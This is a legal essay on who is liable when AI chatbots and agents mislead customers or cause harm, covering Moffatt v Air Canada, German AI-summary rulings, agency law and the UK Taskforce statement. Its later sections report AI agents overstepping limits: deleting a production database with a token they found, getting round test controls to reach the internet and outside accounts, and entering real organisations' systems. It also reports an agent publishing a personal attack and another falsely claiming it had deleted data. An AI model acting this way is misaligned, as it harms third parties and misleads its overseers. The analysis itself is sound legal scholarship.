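The best-known chatbot case involved much less money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused.

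He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". This was a strange defence, because a business is usually responsible for what such people tell customers in the course of their work.

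In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Mr Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It awarded him C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

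The decision does not bind other courts. It was about a misleading statement rather than a contract, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the airline's fare rules. The technology may not have mattered much. Desai and Riedl note that many chatbots match keywords to templates, which can also be wrong.

### Google's AI summaries in the German courts

A false statement can also harm someone who never dealt with the software. In January 2026, an AI-written summary above Google's search results linked a Munich publisher to subscription traps and other dishonest practices when people searched for its name with the German word for a scam. The publisher and a related company said Google's system had confused them with other businesses.

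Google replied that it ran a search engine and had only displayed other people's information automatically. German courts have long treated search engines as indirectly responsible for the results they list, so an operator becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google said the publishers' complaint had not shown an obvious violation.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly liable for the summaries because they were its own content. The interim injunction prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had not asked for damages.

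PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives three main reasons for the ruling: the summaries used new wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left victims without a remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds that the court saw less need to protect summaries than links, because people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries. The court also refused to place the burden of checking on readers.

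The argument about remedies is persuasive. Someone harmed by a false statement that a search engine links to can sue the person who wrote it. When Google's software generates the statement, there is no human author to sue, and only Google can stop its system from repeating it.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin regional court took a different view four days later, rejecting trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. The court thought users saw the summaries as drawing on other websites, and it declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach and warns that the Munich court's approach could encourage companies to suppress too much. The two results are easier to reconcile if the Berlin summaries accurately reflected their sources, because someone else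 would then have made the statements first.

Vetrugno sees the German decisions as converging, citing a Hamburg ruling about a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle, and a May 2026 decision by a higher court in Hamm. But he does not discuss the Berlin decision, and his conclusion that any company using such a system now "owns what that system says" goes too far. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal the ruling. The Hamm court has also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of the disagreement.

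### Instrument or legal agent

These cases mostly attribute the software's output directly to the business behind it. A comment to section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law gives the usual justification, which is that a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be a principal or a legal agent. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

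The comment dates from 2006, and some lawyers doubt that it suits software with more freedom. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, questions whether a human can really intend terms that an AI system settled using its own "judgement". It quotes the scholar LH Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

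This objection is weaker than it sounds, because courts generally decide what someone has agreed to from outward appearances, and the customer in Case B never sees the retailer's instructions. If vague instructions prevented a contract, a business could avoid bad bargains by keeping its software's instructions vague.

Desai and Riedl also reject the idea that an AI agent is a legal agent, because software can neither consent nor fear a penalty. But they think agency law gives engineers a useful list of problems to solve. One is how to act on incomplete instructions. In their example, a manager tells an assistant to get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The manager set no budget and the matter was urgent, so the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the money.

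*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that if a manager sets a limit of $100 and a human assistant spends $150, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50 personally. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its deployer must bear the cost or try to recover it from the developer, whose terms of service will probably disclaim any guarantee that the agent will work perfectly.

Desai and Riedl therefore want technical limits to restrain AI agents in some of the ways that penalties restrain humans. An AI agent usually has to act through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel through which one program sends requests to another. A seller's API can reject an order that lacks proof of payment, however the buyer's agent behaves. In Case B, the retailer's payment system could similarly block any refund outside the policy.

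That would stop the money from leaving, but the agent could still write "we will refund you in full" without access to the payment system. The customer may act on those words before anyone discovers that the refund has failed. The retailer would also need to check the agent's messages before sending them, or have the agent use fixed wording whenever it mentions refunds.

### Apparent authority when the agent exceeds its instructions

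Apparent authority does not require the actor's consent, so it might extend to software. A court could reason that the retailer, by putting software on its website to answer questions about refunds, led customers to believe they could rely on the answers. The court could reach that conclusion without deciding what, if anything, the software believed about its instructions.

For most customers this would produce the same result as direct attribution, since a secret instruction would not count against them under either approach. If the agent offered the customer £24,000 for a £240 coat, she would lose under both, because she could not reasonably believe that the retailer had authorised the offer, and the retailer could rely on the rules about obvious mistakes.

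The two approaches may give different results when the agent acts outside its job. Suppose the refund agent agrees to sell the customer one of the retailer's delivery vans at a normal price. The price doesn't suggest a mistake, so the retailer may have sold a van if everything an instrument does is attributed to its user. Under apparent authority, the customer must explain why she thought a refund assistant could sell vehicles. The phrase "for that purpose" in article 7 of the Model Law might allow a similar limit, because the retailer did not use the system to sell vans.

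Combining the two seems best. A court can treat the agent's messages as the retailer's without pretending that the software is a legal agent, then ask how far a reasonable customer would have relied on them. A clear notice beside the chat window that only staff can approve exceptions should count against the customer, but, as *Moffatt* suggests, a correct policy elsewhere on the site should not.

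Apparent authority works less well when the outsider also uses an AI agent. Suppose the customer's shopping assistant deals with the retailer's agent overnight. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider believed, but the customer was asleep and her software has no beliefs in the legal sense. If a court insisted on an actual belief, she would lose the protection she would have had by typing the messages herself.

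It would be better to ask what a reasonable customer would have believed after reading everything the assistant received, which adapts Mance's test to apparent authority, than to ask what the programmer knew, as the majority did in *Quoine*. The assistant's developer has probably never heard of the retailer. The adapted test would protect the customer against an ordinary mistake by the retailer's agent but would not let her keep £24,000 for a coat.

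The test can also leave her worse off than someone who only used the chat window. An assistant may load the retailer's whole refund policy in a second, including an exclusion that few shoppers would find, and a court may then treat her as having read it. That seems fair if the assistant compared the promise with the policy and went ahead anyway, but harsh if the exclusion was one of thousands of lines it had collected and never used.

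### The refund in Case B

Suppose the customer is considering a £240 coat in a sale. The retailer does not give refunds on sale goods, but its agent tells her she can return the coat within 30 days. She buys it on that basis and later tries to return it. She could sell it second-hand for £90.

| Approach | What it decides about the promise | What she can probably recover |
|---|---|---|
| UETA section 14, or article 12 of the 2005 convention | The lack of human review does not invalidate it. | Whatever ordinary contract law allows |
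| Model Law | It is the retailer's. Where article 8 applies, she cannot rely on it if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and she should have realised. | £240 under contract law, if she returns the coat |
| Direct attribution | It is the retailer's, unless she knew it was a mistake. | £240, if she returns the coat |
| Apparent authority | It binds the retailer if she reasonably believed the agent could make it. | £240, if she returns the coat |
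| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | It was careless information on which she relied. | About £150 if she keeps the coat, or possibly the full benefit of the promise |

The last row is uncertain because damages for misrepresentation normally put a person where she would have been without the false information. The customer would still have her £240 instead of a coat worth £90. The tribunal in *Moffatt* was more generous and gave the passenger the fare he had been led to expect. The Munich ruling adds little here because it concerned false statements that harmed other people, rather than promises to a customer.

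If the agent made the promise only after she had bought the coat, her position would be much weaker. English law does not normally enforce a promise unless the other person gives something in return. She would have given nothing for this one, and she would not have bought the coat in reliance on it. Attributing the agent's words to the retailer would not solve this, because she would have the same difficulty if a human shop assistant had made the promise. She might succeed if she had dropped a genuine complaint in exchange.

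The customer also has to prove what the agent wrote. Mr Moffatt had kept a screenshot. The Munich publishers had recorded the summaries on particular dates, which mattered because Google later told the court that its system had changed and no longer produced the text. If the customer closed the chat window without saving the conversation, the only record may be in the retailer's logs. If her own assistant made the deal, its provider may also have a copy, but she may not know that either record exists.

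## Harm caused by AI agents and the limits of vicarious liability

Unlike the customer in Case B, the supplier whose data the same AI agent deleted has no promise to rely on. If a technician had carelessly deleted the files, the supplier could have held the retailer vicariously liable without showing that the retailer's managers had done anything wrong. English law probably does not allow this when software deletes the files.

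### Why there is no wrong to transfer

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a tort that another person committed. A court must therefore identify a person who committed a tort before it asks whether that person was an employee, or how closely the tort was connected with the job. Only a legal person can owe a duty of care and breach it, and an AI agent is not a legal person. If a retailer's AI agent deletes a folder that any careful technician would have left alone, the agent has not committed a tort, so the retailer cannot be vicariously liable for the deletion.

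Suppose a retailer's technician deletes a supplier's files without looking at them, and the retailer's AI agent makes the same mistake with another supplier's identical files. The first supplier can recover from the retailer by proving that the technician was careless. The second has to find carelessness elsewhere, perhaps in how the retailer chose the agent or set its permissions. The retailer could therefore reduce its liability by replacing technicians with software that is no safer.

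### What the Taskforce leaves to claimants

The leading English account is the Legal Statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, published in final form on 7 July 2026. It does not bind any court, but a judge hearing the supplier's claim would probably take it seriously. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce, and English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

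The Taskforce accepts that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a business can still be vicariously liable for a human who misuses AI. If an employee carelessly tells the agent to clear the supplier's folder without checking what is in it, the retailer is vicariously liable for the employee's carelessness.

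A claimant is therefore better off if a human was involved. A retailer that takes its staff out of the process also removes the people whose torts could make it liable, although doing so may itself be careless. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent.

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses in an AI supply chain, and negligence to be the main basis for claims where no contract applies. A supplier suing a retailer in negligence would have to show that the retailer owed it a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. Mandagere reports that to assess the standard of care, a court will often need to examine how the defendant selected and tested the system, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

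The Taskforce gives little weight to the argument that an agent chose its own actions, which the retailer might make about the deleted files. It compares an AI system to a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm, even when the child acts deliberately. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

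That conclusion is about causation, although on its own it sounds close to strict liability. It prevents a careless defendant from escaping liability by blaming the machine, but it does not make a careful defendant liable. Freshfields also quotes the Taskforce's general position that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which in Case B means the supplier bears it.

The words "of that kind" help claimants because the retailer need not have foreseen that its agent would delete this supplier's folder. It is probably enough if the retailer could have foreseen that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. A retailer would struggle to call that unforeseeable after the incident IMDA cites, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database.

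Proving what happened inside the agent is harder. If a defendant's own breach of duty left a gap in the evidence, such as when a retailer fails to keep logs it should have kept, a court can read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The supplier's expert could also give a copy of the agent the same task many times, with and without an approval step, and see how often the files survive. In a 2002 case about asbestos, the House of Lords went further and let claimants succeed by showing that a breach had materially increased the risk. According to A&O Shearman, courts have not applied that approach outside personal injury, so the supplier should not count on it.

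The Taskforce is confident about English law as a whole, but A&O Shearman notes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless existing tort law develops.

### The hospital's duty and the retailer's

The Taskforce added non-delegable duties to its draft after a consultation in January and February 2026. They are the most useful addition for claimants who cannot prove that the deployer was careless. Mandagere's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duty of someone whose work on a highway creates dangers for people using it.

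In the Taskforce's main example, an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has assumed responsibility for. A&O Shearman adds that the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

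A contribution claim requires that the developer is also liable to the patient. The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too and nobody could have prevented the tool's mistake. In *AA*, the High Court of Australia required a failure of care by either the holder of the duty or the person doing the work, but software cannot be careful or careless. A court could reject the patient's claim because no person was careless, or it could hold the Trust liable if a radiologist who read the scan the same way would have been careless.

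The radiologist test is better because a hospital patient does not choose whether a person or a program reads her scan, and her rights should not depend on which one does. The summaries of the Taskforce's statement point towards the same result, since Mishcon de Reya reports that the holder of the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

### Treating the deployer as an employer

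Some American scholars would apply respondeat superior to AI by analogy, so that no one has to find a careless human. Lior (2020) makes the fullest case in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Lior argues that an AI agent's victim can recover only from the people behind it, and that only those people can buy insurance, choose a better system or monitor it, while the victim can usually do nothing to protect herself.

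She argues that strict liability affects how much people use AI as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 100,000 deletions a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, one of them destroys £40,000 worth of somebody else's data, an average loss of 40p per deletion. Under negligence, a careful retailer pays none of this, so it has no reason to consider the loss when deciding what work to give the agent. Under strict liability, the retailer will use the agent only where it saves more than 40p per deletion.

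Lior thinks an AI agent cannot go on a "frolic of its own", as an employee can, because it exists only to serve its principal's purposes. Everything it does would therefore fall within the scope of its employment. She also rejects Yavar Bathaee's narrower proposal to confine this liability to autonomous systems in critical or especially risky settings. She argues that failures of opaque systems can harm other people in ordinary settings too.

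Lior concedes that the principal in her scheme is really "primarily liable", because the AI agent has no liability of its own for the principal to take over. The distinction matters because an insurance policy may cover vicarious liability but exclude the policyholder's own, and an employer can at least try to recover its loss from a careless employee. Her proposal is better understood as a new strict liability for using AI, and a judge may think that only a legislature should create one. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Lior still calls respondeat superior "extremely apt" for AI, but acknowledges that lawyers have so far rejected it or barely explored it.

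Strict liability can rest on grounds other than employment. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has long made the keepers of animals with known dangerous tendencies pay for the harm those animals do, without finding that the animal did anything wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a related approach on Oxford Law Blogs. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and want legal standards that hold the people and companies who design, deploy and use them accountable.

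### A reward for controlling less

An employer is liable for its employees' actions partly because it controls them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes another scholar's warning that if courts apply this reasoning naively to AI, operators will be less likely to be liable for more autonomous agents, because they have less control over them. Operators could then avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

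If liability depends on the control a retailer actually exercises over its agent, a careful retailer that approves every bulk deletion and limits the agent to a few folders looks like an employer. A careless retailer that gives its agent full access and tells it to "keep the storage tidy" looks like the customer of an independent contractor.

Courts can avoid part of this problem by asking what the retailer could have controlled. Lior quotes a Wisconsin court's rule that respondeat superior requires the principal to have "control or the right to control" the agent's physical conduct. A retailer has that right if it can change its agent's permissions or switch the agent off, even if it never does. The contractor exception also fits software poorly. In *Barclays*, the doctor was outside the bank's control because he ran his own practice, and his victims could in principle have sued him. An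 AI agent runs no business, and the only parties behind it are the companies that made and deployed it.

Kolt would prefer to allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A court could consider who saw the results of safety tests, who could change the agent, and who could afford precautions. Prevention is a sensible criterion because it removes the incentive to ignore risks. Allocating liability by resources is more doubtful, since it will tend to single out the richest company in the supply chain, and in *BXB* the UK Supreme Court rejected ability to pay as a ground for extending liability.

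Kolt also suggests a rule based on section 7.05 of the *Restatement*, which makes a principal liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under that rule, the retailer that gave its agent full access is more likely to be liable than the one that approved its deletions, as it surely should be. But section 7.05 covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

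The Taskforce's approach creates a different incentive. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what the system does in autonomous mode.

### Objections to the analogy with employees

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes three objections to treating AI agents as legal agents. The objections affect the supplier's claim in very different ways.

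Agency law assumes a single principal, but the user and the companies that train, host and adapt a model all influence what it does. This makes it harder to choose a defendant in many cases. It matters less in Case B, where the retailer chose the agent's task and gave it access to the files.

They also argue that AI agents cannot fulfil a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Their examples include an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email, and another that assured a researcher it had deleted some names that were still in its working context. These failures are a good reason to be careful about what an agent is allowed to do, but a legal agent owes those duties to the principal, so an outsider injured by a disloyal or incompetent employee can still sue the employer. An employer that knows its workers are unreliable usually gets less sympathy.

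Cheong and colleagues' remaining objection is that liability cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Lior can answer that she wants liability to deter the principal. Their argument that the scope-of-employment test does not fit AI agents is stronger. Courts often decide whether an employee was still doing the job by looking at personal motives or failings such as drunkenness, and an AI agent has neither.

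English judges could probably decide an ordinary case without identifying a motive. They ask how closely the wrong was connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do, and deleting the wrong files is very closely connected with an authorised task of tidying storage. The test would be much harder to apply if the agent had stopped tidying and started doing something nobody asked for. Cheong and colleagues keep the underlying idea that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm, or requiring defendants who hold the evidence to disprove fault.

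### Sorting cases by how people use the agent

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks no single rule can cover every case and would choose the rule based on how the human and the agent worked together. If the human controls each step, Yao treats the AI as a pure tool and applies ordinary product liability law. If the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao calls this collaborative planning and compares the agent to an independent contractor. Collaboration also includes people who follow an AI system's advice, such as a lawyer who cites cases it invented, and Yao compares them to professionals who rely on a consultant. If the agent replaces the goal with one that nobody gave it, Yao calls this autonomous drift and compares it to an employee's frolic.

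A court would use the agent's log to classify the step that caused harm. It would check whether a human set the goal, whether the agent's reasoning connected that goal to the step, and whether the agent had permission to take the step. It would also ask whether the agent should have stopped for confirmation because the step was irreversible or affected someone else.

A February 2026 incident shows why Yao classifies individual steps rather than whole incidents. An operator had told a coding agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. After a software maintainer rejected its code, the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him without the operator's review. Setting the task was collaborative, but the agent drifted when it responded to criticism of its code with an attack. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy it knowingly gave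 the agent and whether it ignored warning signs.

Yao and Lior apply the doctrine of frolic to AI agents and reach opposite results. Lior argues that an AI agent can never go on a frolic, so its principal is always liable. Yao treats an agent that drifts as being on a frolic, which ends the user's liability and makes the developer strictly liable for selling a system that could drift without checking back. Yao's rule is fairer to an individual whose assistant does something bizarre, but less convincing for a retailer that adapts an agent and sets it to work on other people's data. It also leaves the victim worse off if the developer is abroad or insolvent, or if the relevant product liability law does not cover software. A&O Shearman notes that in England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it forms part of a physical product.

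The comparison with contractors also raises Kolt's problem again. Yao says that a user who sets only a goal should generally not be liable for harmful means the agent chose, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved them. But a user who knowingly switches off safeguards bears more of the fault, and if logs are missing, Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences against whoever controlled the logging. The retailer in Case B would probably have configured both the permissions and the logs, so it might not escape liability under this scheme either.

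### Inferring intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay address a different gap. Some legal rules depend on intent, and an AI agent's victim may be unable to show that any human intended the act. They argue that courts cannot observe intentions directly, so judges already infer them from conduct, and even attribute them to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the human or company responsible.

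They propose five factors: how much initiative the system took, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and how risky the setting was. To test persistence, they ran 50 trials in which an agent met repeated failures. The agent did not drift from its objective in any trial, even when it gave up on achieving it.

Their approach might help with the scope-of-employment test. If the log shows that the agent deleted the supplier's files to free up space, a court could infer that it was acting for the retailer's purposes without deciding whether it had a mind. The approach would help less with the supplier's main difficulty, which is establishing carelessness, because proving that the agent deleted the files on purpose does not show that anyone failed to meet a standard.

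Opacity is the most questionable factor, because being unable to explain a system is not evidence that the system acted with a purpose. Gervais and Nay are really making a good point about proof, which is that courts may reasonably draw inferences against a defendant that controlled a system and cannot explain what it did. They also insist that attribution should leave responsibility with humans. They argue that if courts treated an AI system's behaviour as legally meaningless, each human involved could use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

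### California's ban on blaming the machine

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly caused the harm.

The Act leaves other defences available, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A claimant suing in negligence must still prove a duty, a breach, causation and loss. According to Yao, the Act rejects autonomy as a complete excuse but does not settle how to divide responsibility.

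In Case B, a Californian retailer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent deleted the files on its own. It could argue that it had tested the agent properly and that nobody could have foreseen such a deletion. Judges may find it hard to separate these arguments, because an agent's autonomy is often the reason nobody foresaw what it did. The Act's practical effect will depend on whether judges let defendants present the forbidden defence as an argument about foreseeability. In England, the Taskforce's comparison with a child has much the same effect, since a careless defendant cannot blame the machine but a careful one still has a defence.

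### The software vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v Workday*, a federal case in California, offers another approach to the problem. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and had been turned down for all of them.

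American discrimination statutes count an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of Mr Mobley's case against Workday proceed, because he had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting candidates to the company. She saw no good reason to distinguish between human and software decision-makers for this purpose. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

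The legal agent in this case is Workday, a company that can consent to act for others and pay damages. The court did not need to treat the software as an agent, so it avoided the obstacle that defeats vicarious liability. Unlike respondeat superior, which makes the principal pay for the agent's tort, the result makes the agent directly liable under the statute.

This works well where a vendor runs the system and a statute extends to agents. It helps the supplier in Case B much less, because no comparable statute covers deleted data. If an outside company ran the retailer's agent day to day, the supplier could look for carelessness by that company's staff, but an English court might treat the company as an independent contractor, as the court treated the security firm in *Burger*.

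### The deleted data in Case B

Suppose the retailer tells its AI agent to free up storage by removing duplicate files. The supplier keeps product specifications on the same system, and no contract covers their loss. The retailer tested the agent before using it, required approval for large deletions and kept backups for 30 days. The agent mistakes the supplier's current specifications for duplicates without opening them, and deletes them over two months in batches too small to need approval. By the time anyone notices, the earliest backups have gone. Recreating the lost files costs £40,000. A judge finds that the retailer's precautions were reasonable.

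| Route | Does the supplier recover from the retailer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | The retailer took reasonable care. |
| Non-delegable duty | Probably not | The retailer is unlikely to owe such a duty to another business. |
| Vicarious liability as it stands | No, unless an employee was careless | The agent cannot commit a tort. |
| Lior's strict liability | Yes, £40,000 | The retailer's agent caused the loss in the course of its work. |
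| Liability as if the agent were an employee | Yes, £40,000 | A careful technician would have opened the files first. |

The negligence claim might fail even if the retailer had been careless, because English courts are cautious about compensating purely financial loss and might treat lost data as that kind of loss. The supplier could also sue the developer, but it would again have to prove that the developer owed it a duty and breached it.

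A non-delegable duty would help a hospital patient far more than it would help this supplier. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption reserved the relevant kind of duty for people who are especially vulnerable or dependent and already in the defendant's care. A business that stores files on a customer's system can protect itself by making its own copies or negotiating a contract.

Vicarious liability could still apply if one of the retailer's employees had received an alert about the deletions and dismissed it without looking. The company's precautions would then be no defence, because it would be liable for the employee's carelessness rather than its own.

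Under Lior's rule, the supplier wins without proving that anyone was careless. This goes further than the law does for human employees, since the retailer would not be vicariously liable for a careful technician's accident. The rule in the last row of the table avoids this difference by making the retailer liable if a human employee who did what the agent did would have committed a tort. That would stop a business from improving its legal position merely by replacing staff with software, but it would not make the business liable for every accident.

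This test seems the best of the five for a commercial deployer, although it would probably need legislation in England, given the Taskforce's view of the existing law. The standard of a careful technician is too low for agents that do work no human could do, or that do their work much better than humans. A court could expect more of specialised agents, as the *Restatement* does of agents with special skills. Kolt warns that a higher standard might lead well-resourced developers to avoid building such agents and leave the work to companies that would do it less safely.

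A court might reduce the damages under any of these routes if the supplier was partly to blame, for example because it had ignored a warning to keep its own copies. The supplier also needs evidence that the agent never opened the files, and only the retailer's logs are likely to contain it. If it was reasonable for the retailer to keep those logs no longer than its backups, then deleting them breached no duty, and the court has no breach to justify reading the supplier's evidence generously.

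## AI agents that exceed their instructions or answer to several parties

So far in Case B, the retailer has chosen its AI agent's task, given the agent access and run it. In practice, several companies may share those roles, and an agent may do something that none of them asked for. Both happened in 2026, and some of the companies published detailed accounts.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

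In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Brinsa recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

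PocketOS deployed the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and Cursor supplied the tool that turned the model into an agent. It is less clear who granted the access, because the token belonged to PocketOS but nobody had given it to the agent for this task. Railway's tokens carried broad permissions, and its system let a single request erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed these arrangements more than the model's behaviour. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, he blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", apparently Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive joined the public discussion and helped restore the data within an hour, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's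 Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), though this help did not amount to an admission of liability.

PocketOS was both the deployer and the main victim, so a rule that makes the deployer pay would leave it to cover its own loss and whatever it owed the car rental businesses that depended on it.

### Tests that reached other companies' systems

The summer's incidents happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal test, had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had tried to keep the test off the internet, but the agents got around its controls and searched for the test's answers. They also used four accounts on other services.

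OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". That may well be true of the intrusion itself, but an internal team had seen agents reach the internet against the rules in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A court could judge that choice without ruling on whether anyone directed the agents.

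OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environment. Anthropic instructed the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

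| Incident | Who deployed the agent | Who supplied the model | How the agent got access | Who suffered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS | Anthropic, through Cursor | A Railway token in an unrelated file | PocketOS and its customers |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | It got round OpenAI's controls | Hugging Face and account holders elsewhere |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Anthropic | An internet connection left open by mistake | The organisations it entered |

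A fourth organisation, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test the institute ran itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access was deliberate in this case. If only deployers were liable, any victim would have a claim against the British government but not against Anthropic.

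### What the companies accepted

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The phrase "as if" lets the company commit to repairs without conceding that it alone would be liable. The same report states that both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connection and read the logs more carefully.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had found a fourth incident, from January, and concluded instead that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they discounted evidence that their targets were real. Whoever built and checked the environment might be liable for an open connection, while the company that trained the model might be liable for its tendency to ignore evidence. The revised account is more credible because it is less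 favourable to Anthropic, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. But most injured companies would have to rely on an explanation written by a potential defendant.

It is also unclear whether these models exceeded their instructions. PocketOS's agent did something nobody had asked for, whereas Anthropic's models were told to break into a computer but given no list of the computers they could access. Judging by the instructions alone, they would seem to have obeyed. The retailer in Case B would be in much the same position if it told its agent to clear storage without specifying whose files it could delete.

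### Shadow principals

Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law has no adequate way to deal with an AI agent's developer. The user appears to be the principal, but the developer designed and built the system and continues to influence what it does. Lee calls the developer a "shadow principal" because this influence is persistent, extensive and hard to see, though incomplete.

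An agent that acts for a principal is normally under that principal's control, but an AI agent may not be. The agent in Case B acts for the retailer, but the developer's training largely determines how it responds to obstacles, and the retailer may be unable to change that.

Under agency law, an outsider who makes a contract with a legal agent can usually enforce it against a principal whom the agent never mentioned. However, this rule applies only if the agent was acting for that principal, and software that tidies a retailer's storage is not acting for its developer. The rule would fit better if a developer had secretly set a shopping assistant to favour shops that paid the developer a commission, since the assistant would then be serving the developer as well as the shopper.

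Lee writes about developers, but platforms can have the same kind of influence. Railway's choice to let one request erase everything helped determine how much damage PocketOS's agent did, even though Railway gave the agent no instructions.

Lee would adapt agency law to cover shadow principals rather than abandon it. That seems right, provided the adapted law treats them as only incomplete principals. A developer that has never heard of the retailer cannot know which folders matter to a supplier. Treating the developer as the principal for every deletion would hold it responsible for instructions it never saw.

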